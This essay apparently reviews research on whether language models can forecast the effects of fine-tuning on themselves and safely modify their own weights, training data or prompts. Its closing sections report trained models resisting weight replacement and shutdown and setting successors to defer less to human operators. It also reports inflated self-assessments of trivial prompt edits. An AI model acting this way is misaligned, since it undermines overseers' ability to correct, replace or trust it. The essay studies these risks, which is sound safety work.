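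General knowledge about training can also mislead a forecaster. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked models to predict the rest of a training run's loss curve, which tracks how badly the model being trained fits its data. On fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5's forecasts were worse when it was given a full description of the run than when it saw only the early part of the curve. In one run of ten passes through the data, the loss stood at 0.625 when the forecast began and ended at 0.526. Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full description, while GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 0.529 with the same description. On the set of runs where the description most often made Opus 5's forecasts worse, 43 of Opus 5's 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting, so it seems to have applied a textbook expectation about repeated data that did not hold for these runs.

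The frontier models forecast better when given a table of how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. This helped them more than anything they could work out from the examples. The table raised the AUROC of the three frontier models tested from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first model in the table.

### Four signals and a logistic regression

The best forecaster in the study splits the problem into parts. It uses four signals, all available before the target model is fine-tuned on the new dataset:

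- f is how often this failure mode emerged in the training runs.
- c is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure. GPT-5 explores the dataset with search and sampling tools and writes a report of at most 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers average five such scores.
- m is the highest value of c for any of the 16 failure modes, which serves as a measure of how broadly the dataset corrupts a model.
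- s is how often the target model picks the misaligned option before training.

The researchers rescale each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training runs. A logistic regression then combines them into a probability P:

z = −1.97 + 0.96f − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19s

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If c and m are both one standard deviation above average and the other two stay average, z rises to −0.07 and the forecast to 48%. The weight on c is negative because c and m are almost the same variable, with a correlation of 0.97, so it isn't evidence that pushing a model towards a failure makes the failure less likely. Dropping c barely changes the AUROC.

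This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, about a fifth lower than the constant forecast's 0.172. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases by risk nearly as well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's. Someone deciding whether to go ahead with a training run would need both a good ranking and accurate probabilities.

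The failure mode's base rate, f, reaches an AUROC of 0.713 by itself, better than any simply prompted frontier model. But f is the same for every dataset, so it can't distinguish between datasets for the same failure mode. Within a failure mode, a forecaster that uses f and s without reading the data reaches an average AUROC of 0.700. Adding the content signals raises this to about 0.80, so reading the data helps to identify dangerous datasets.

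The forecaster has very little information about the model, because only s differs between models trained on the same dataset, and the effect of s is small and statistically fragile. Chen and colleagues describe the system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. They also estimated that the failure mode could account for at most 8% of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for at most 33%, the model for at most 19%, and the way a particular model reacts to a particular dataset for at most 40%, although that last share includes noise in the labels. A model with special knowledge of how its own weights would respond to training could explain variation in that last share, which the best forecaster largely leaves unexplained.

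The researchers also used the forecasts to clean data. From 1,000 conversations in the public UltraChat collection, a classifier removed 244 that seemed responsible for a predicted failure. Models trained on the remaining conversations picked misaligned options less often than models trained on the full set. But on GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better, and in long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data had no clear advantage over the unfiltered data. The benchmark's outcomes all come from multiple-choice questions, so forecasts that predict them well may not predict how a model behaves in open conversation.

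### Side effects that surprise people

Forecasts would be most useful for training data that looks harmless, since anyone who reads a dataset of flattering business advice would already be suspicious of it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and found after deployment that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

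Because researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, Ye and colleagues built a system to search for more. Given a target behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if from the 19th century, it looks for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and responses that produce the behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The search favours datasets that a language model rates as natural and whose effect it can't predict. It found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

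They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right half the time, because most datasets produce several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets.

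This seems to conflict with the same model's near-chance accuracy on the forecasting benchmark. Part of the explanation is that when GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behaviour a dataset was built to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human researchers. But counting only the intended behaviour, the model was still right 57% of the time, against 21% for the human researchers and 12.5% for guessing, so it has some real skill. The task is also easier because the forecaster knows that the dataset has a side effect and only has to say which one, whereas most cases in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues have no side effect large enough to count. A model may be able to predict the direction of a dataset's effect without being able to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.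 Larger models were not reliably better at the easier task.

Ye and colleagues also trained five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets produced their side effect in all five. Much of the information needed to predict side effects is therefore in the data. The side effect appeared in all five models for 84% of the datasets where all three AI auditors had guessed it, compared with 53% of those where all three had missed it. The side effects that are hardest to foresee also depend more on which model is trained, so reading the data more carefully may not be enough to predict them. Some effects disappeared when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again, which limits how accurate any forecast could be.

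### Training a model on the outcomes of fine-tuning

Inkling's forecasts improved once it had trained on past outcomes. Researchers have also tried a more direct version of this with small Qwen models, in which the model learns to give the answer that a fine-tuned copy of itself would give. This is meta-training, because each training example summarises an entire fine-tuning run. One step works as follows:

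1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one domain, for example harmful career advice.
2. Ask the copy a question from another domain, such as how much to invest. Suppose it recommends putting everything into shares.
3. Show the original model a sample of the career examples, followed by the investment question. Without meta-training, it might reply that it cannot give unethical advice.
4. Adjust the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more probable.

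In effect, this teaches the model to treat examples in its prompt as though it had trained on them. The researchers set aside half of their 100 domains of advice. For meta-training, they used every combination of the other 50 in which one domain supplied the examples and the same or another domain supplied the question, 2,500 in all. They tested the model on the remaining combinations, in which one or both domains were new. A language model rated how evil the predicted and real answers were, from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical difference between the two ratings.

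The strongest baselines used real answers from fine-tuned copies but shuffled them, so that an answer no longer came from the right combination of domains. One of these baselines captured how fine-tuned copies usually answer a kind of question, whatever they trained on. The 4-billion-parameter meta-trained model beat all the baselines on all three kinds of new combination.

The model with 0.5 billion parameters did worse than the shuffled baselines. For this model, shuffling the training domains hardly changed the answers, so it barely mattered what a copy had trained on. Because there was almost nothing to forecast, this failure is weak evidence about whether a small model could learn to forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

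The success at 4 billion parameters is limited too, because a forecaster that has learned that training on bad advice in one domain leads to bad advice in others can apply the same rule to every combination. The researchers therefore moved to trivial preferences and beliefs with no obvious connection to one another. A 14-billion-parameter model did well, but the links it had to predict were still fairly natural. For instance, a model trained to say that its dream job is being an artist becomes more likely to say it handles stress through creative activities.

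Prediction worked less well on one harder example. The researchers trained a copy of the model to name places associated with numbers, with answers such as "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, this copy named Poland and Germany. The original model, shown the examples, named Ukraine and Russia before meta-training and Belgium and Montenegro afterwards. Meta-training had apparently taught it that its usual answer would change, but not what it would change to.

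The researchers wanted to test the method on side effects that people can't predict, but they could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters, even with datasets that had produced such effects in larger models. That test still hasn't been done, but the collection by Ye and colleagues may make it possible, because its datasets work on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also suggest using the collection to train forecasters.

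Even a good result on that test would not show that a model has special information about itself unless a different model, trained on the same fine-tuning outcomes, did worse. Meta-training also changes the model, so the forecaster is no longer quite the model whose training it has learned to predict. Blandfort and Pawar measured a shift of this kind when they trained models to predict their own current behaviour. A developer could keep the original model and use the meta-trained version only for forecasts, but the forecasts would then come from a separate, though closely related, model.

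### Predictive information in the activations

A model's activations may contain information about how training will change it, even if the model can't express that information in words. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in models with emergent misalignment. These models become more harmful on some questions than others. For example, a Qwen coding model trained on insecure code had an average harmlessness score of about 74 out of 100 on a question about making quick money and 99 on one about a dinner party.

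Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded the model's activations while it read each question. They took 150 random directions d and computed (a·d)² for each, where a is the activation vector. From these values, they fitted a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 22 to 52% of the variance. In the best case, a model trained on risky financial advice, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average.

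The regression has to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it is not yet a full forecast, because someone must run the training first. A developer could use it to identify further questions to worry about, but not to decide whether to start the run. The predictions may also depend on the question's topic, which the activations encode, rather than on anything about the model itself. For example, almost any misaligned model is likely to give bad advice when asked about quick money. Activations from an earlier version of the model, before it learned to follow instructions, predicted the scores about as well. Zhang and colleagues did not test activations from an unrelated model, which would show how much of the information is specific to the model being trained.

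Another of their results comes closer to explaining how side effects spread. They measured how much the base model's representation of a test question overlaps with its representations of the training prompts. The greater the overlap at the last token of the prompt, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation on average, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. The relation was much weaker in the final layer. A developer can compute the overlap before fine-tuning to predict which questions will shift along with the training data, but it doesn't indicate whether the shift will be harmful.

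Other methods start from the training data. Ye and colleagues mention persona vectors, a 2025 technique based on directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, as one way to screen data before training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the system prompt that makes the model before fine-tuning fit the dataset best. An AI auditor reads this prompt as a substitute for the weight change, which is not human-readable, and predicts five ways in which fine-tuning might change the model.

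Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the training inside the model. They run the untrained model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each one. They add this average, h, to the model's activations a while it answers test questions:

a′ = a + αh

The steered model's behaviour is the forecast, and α sets the strength of the steering. The idea is plausible because some fine-tuning acts much like adding a single vector. The researchers tested it on datasets that make a model favour something the data never openly mentions. GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in these datasets. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

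| Hidden favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but misses nearly all of the change, and stronger steering would not have fixed it, because the model's output then becomes repetitive nonsense. The New York forecast is in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also cut the model's mentions of New York, to 0.8%, so the drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general, and the average of the examples did not reflect it.

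Even the two good forecasts look better than they would in practice, because Wang and colleagues reported the best result they got with values of α between 0 and 8. The best value differs between models and tasks, and a developer cannot know it before training the model.

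## Whether this is enough for deliberate self-modification

A model that set out to change itself would have to run a loop something like this:

1. Describe how it behaves now.
2. Choose a change, such as a dataset to train on.
3. Forecast what the change will do, including its side effects.
4. Apply the change to a copy of itself.
5. Check how the copy behaves.
6. Keep the copy or go back to the old version.

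Measurement can replace much of the self-knowledge in this loop. The system can learn how it behaves now by running itself on test questions, which is more reliable than asking itself. Instead of predicting the effect of fine-tuning, it can fine-tune a copy and observe the result, provided that the trial takes little time and compute, the copy can do no harm, and the old version still exists. The system has to predict the effect when one of these conditions fails, for instance when a training run takes months or when the model is serving users while it changes.

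Choosing and checking changes always requires a little foresight. The system must have some idea of what might help, although a poor idea is enough if it can try hundreds of changes. Writing the tests also requires some idea of what might go wrong.

### What a mediocre forecast is worth

Suppose a system has 100 candidate fine-tuning runs, 22 of which would go wrong, and a forecaster correctly identifies 70% of the bad runs and 70% of the good ones.

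| | Run would go wrong | Run would go well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster warns against it | 15.4 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| Forecaster approves it | 6.6 | 54.6 | 61.2 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The forecaster catches about 15 of the bad runs, misses about 7 and raises about 23 false alarms. The failure rate comes from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, where each case covered only one kind of failure, so the share of runs with any failure would be higher. The 70% figure is an assumption, roughly based on their best forecaster's result.

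If the system goes ahead only with the approved runs, its failure rate drops from 22% to about 11%, but it gives up 23 good runs. This is a real gain for a single change, but a self-modifying system would make many. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of ten approved changes goes wrong is 1 − (1 − 6.6/61.2)¹⁰, or about 68%, compared with 92% without the forecaster. Such a forecast can't replace checking, but it can help identify which changes need the most checking. Testing only the 39 runs with a warning would find 15 of the 22 failures, if the tests were perfect.

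### Models that write their own training data

In a system called SEAL, a model goes through most of this loop without making a forecast. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, give the model a short factual passage and ask it to write a list of implications. They fine-tune a copy on the passage and the list, then remove the passage and ask the copy questions about it. In general form, for a piece of training data e that the model has written,

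θ′ = finetune(θ, e)

r(e) = 1 if θ′ does better on the questions than θ, and 0 otherwise

θ stands for the model's weights and r for the reward. For the passages, the researchers rewarded only the best of several lists, then trained the model to write more lists like the rewarded ones.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding implications of the passage that the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of rewarded practice it reached 47.0%. The model learned through practice which data works, which seems to be a form of practical foresight, although nobody asked it to predict a result. This is only weak evidence of special self-knowledge, because implications written by GPT-4.1 did almost as well, at 46.3%.

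Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds. One round used 50 passages with five lists each, so it would take two or three hours if the trials ran one after another. That is practical for a small model and a short passage, but the time needed would rise steeply for a large model and a long training run.

The reward covered only the questions about the current passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. They suggest adding a penalty for this forgetting to the reward, but the penalty would cover only the abilities that someone had thought to measure.

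In SEAL, people had written the instruction that tells the model what kind of data to produce. In a later study, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write its own instructions and choose some of the training settings. The model was worse than people at choosing what to try, even with measured feedback on every attempt. Its best result, with a record of its best and worst earlier instructions to consult, was 45.1%, while the best human-written instruction, which asks for several rewritings of the passage, reached 50.3%. The model's proposals also soon became similar to one another.

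### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models their own weights, a programming environment and up to 20 chances to run themselves. A model could overwrite weights with values it had worked out, but the environment blocked any form of training. The model could also request a paired test, in which its edited and unedited versions answered the same mathematics problems with the same random seeds. For each problem, the test took the difference between the two versions' shares of correct answers. It then reported the average difference and its standard error, which estimates the noise.

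The 27-billion-parameter model often failed to finish its answers. In one session, 80.5% of its practice answers hit the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and weakened the direction that separated them in a late layer. This made things worse in tests. After several more failures, it moved to an early layer and removed 5% of the direction there. In three tests, this edit gained 4 correct answers and lost 2, gained 6 and lost 5, and gained 14 and lost 4. Only the last would be much evidence by itself. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The model's first ideas about what would help were wrong, and it succeeded because it tested them.

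In a later set-up, the researchers tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

The smaller models had the same tools but used them badly. The 4-billion-parameter model kept adding edits even though its tests showed that the edited version solved no problems, and it withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not have revealed any drop in accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

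The 27-billion-parameter model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it did the same to 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%. The model did not foresee the harm from changing the healthy ones.

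Judging a change remains difficult even with a stronger editor. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) recounts that MIT researchers had GPT-6 Astra remove a fault from a small language model by editing its weights. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, then ran 16 searches for such edits on two Qwen3.5 models. Three searches with the same mathematical goal and the same starting model gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points on new problems. An edit to the larger model gained 29.7 points on the practice problems but lost 0.35 points on the real test. GPT-6 Astra discarded that edit, and in six of the 16 searches it kept the original weights.

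Side effects were also large. One edit meant to improve mathematics raised the small model's score on a science benchmark by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from an edit made for that benchmark. Other edits lowered scores on tasks they did not target.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 run the loop on their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Changes to a prompt are easier to judge than changes to weights. A model can read its whole prompt, a test conversation shows the effect at once, and deleting the prompt restores the old model exactly. The weights of the model judging the change also stay the same. The experiment therefore tests how well models judge changes to themselves under easy conditions, and it can't show whether they could foresee the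 effects of fine-tuning.

Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, hold test conversations with a copy that used the draft, and then adopt it, reject it or declare the work finished. In each run, Stroganov told the model to do whatever it liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better. Each model had three runs per instruction, for a total of 54 runs, usually limited to 20 rounds each.

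| Model | Runs it ended itself | Drafts it rejected | Audit: new prompt better | Audit: old prompt better | Audit: no reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

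Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. The two Claude models always stopped, on average after about three rounds. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and it still had not stopped. In one of those rounds, GPT-4o changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", kept the prompt's structure, and described the result as a remarkable evolution.

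The audit in the last three columns tested whether the changes were improvements, using runs in which the models had been told to make themselves better and questions from the models' own tests. Stroganov generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged each pair in both orders without being told which was which, and a win counted only if the same answer won both times. GPT-4o never reliably favored answers from either prompt, and GPT-5.1 more often chose answers from its old prompt.

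Opus started with no prompt, and its good result comes mostly from adding the first one. The two Claude models made so few later changes that the audit has only six comparisons for them. The newer prompt won two, lost two, and two were undecided. Across all five audited models, the first prompt beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5. These numbers are small, and because each model judged itself, the audit shows only whether the model could tell a difference, not whether an outside judge might have seen one.

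Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and found no case in which a model considered that a difference between two versions might be noise, or repeated a test to find out. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so if it compares one answer from each of two equally good prompts, the new prompt will look better about half the time. A model that adopts every apparent improvement could keep changing itself indefinitely without getting better. The weight-editing model avoided this partly because Fan and colleagues had built the paired test for it.

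### The case for trial and reversal

Self-modification arguably needs good experiments and hardly any foresight. A system that keeps its old version, tests each modified copy properly and discards the bad ones can improve even if it understands very little about itself.

Early stopping seems to support this view even for emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of each model at intervals while fine-tuning it on insecure code. They then tested every saved version for insecure coding and for misalignment, so they did not have to predict when misalignment would begin. Seven of their training runs on open models ended in misalignment. In five of these, a saved version had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In the other two, the last version without significant misalignment had learned 75% of the task in one run and 87% in the other.

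OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide such intermediate versions, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

They decided whether a saved version was misaligned by comparing it with a model trained on secure code. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset is flawed has no clean version of it to train a comparison model on. The developer could compare with the base model instead, but that would also pick up the ordinary drift that any fine-tuning causes.

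### Measurement finds only what someone tests

Early stopping worked much less well on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average 39% of the way through training. No saved version reached 90% of the task performance and also showed no misalignment.

The choice of test mattered too. Training on insecure code made the model more misaligned or less truthful in 15 runs, but did both in only 5. A developer who tested only for misalignment would have missed the damage in eight of those 15 runs. Test results could also depend on the prompts. With adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a model trained on secure code.

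The same problem affects a model that experiments on itself. The paired tests that Fan and colleagues provided count finished, correct answers to mathematics problems, so they would not reveal that an edit had made the model less honest.

Imperfect forecasts and self-reports can still help testers decide what to measure. For example, a tester can respond to a forecast that training may make a model less truthful by measuring its truthfulness. If the forecast is wrong, the tester has run one unnecessary test, whereas relying on a wrong forecast instead of testing could leave damage to the model undetected. A forecaster that raises many false alarms could still be useful for choosing tests, as long as it sometimes names a side effect the tester would not have thought of.

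### When the changed model is the judge

In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, the original, unedited model always decided whether to keep an edit, and every session started again from that model. This prevents an edit from affecting the model that judges it, but a system that improves over many rounds would have to let a changed model make these decisions or keep relying on an old and perhaps weaker one. As one next step, they propose letting the edited model run the next session.

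A model may misjudge itself after fine-tuning, as some realigned models did when they rated themselves nearly harmless. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the record out of date.

Fine-tuning might also change what the model tries to preserve. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. "I" referred to the weights in the training data for one version of each model, and to the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences in the data for others. Another model checked that the training data expressed no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

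The researchers then described hypothetical situations and asked the models to choose between options. In one, a maintainer wants to replace the current weights with others that work equally well and delete every copy of the old ones. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the replacement 45 percentage points more often than the base models did. Those that had learned to identify with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. Most of the trained models also became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so the training did not make them more protective in general.

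In another situation, the model configures a more capable successor. The base models set the successor to follow the human operator in 96% of cases. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41 to 46% of cases, and trained the successor as a continuation of themselves about as often.

Undoing a failed change also means replacing the current weights, so a model that had come to identify with its weights might argue for keeping a bad change. A test of its mathematical ability would not reveal why. Archiving the rejected version might reduce this resistance. The same models approved of being shut down 74% of the time when an identical copy would continue elsewhere, compared with 47% for the base models.

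These are stated preferences in multiple-choice scenarios, and no model could act on them. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. But training on plain statements about identity produced these preferences as a side effect, and self-modifying models might well write such statements into their own training data. The risk is greatest if the changed model alone decides whether to revert. Fan and colleagues recommend testing each self-modified model for safety as well as skill, then having a person confirm it before use.
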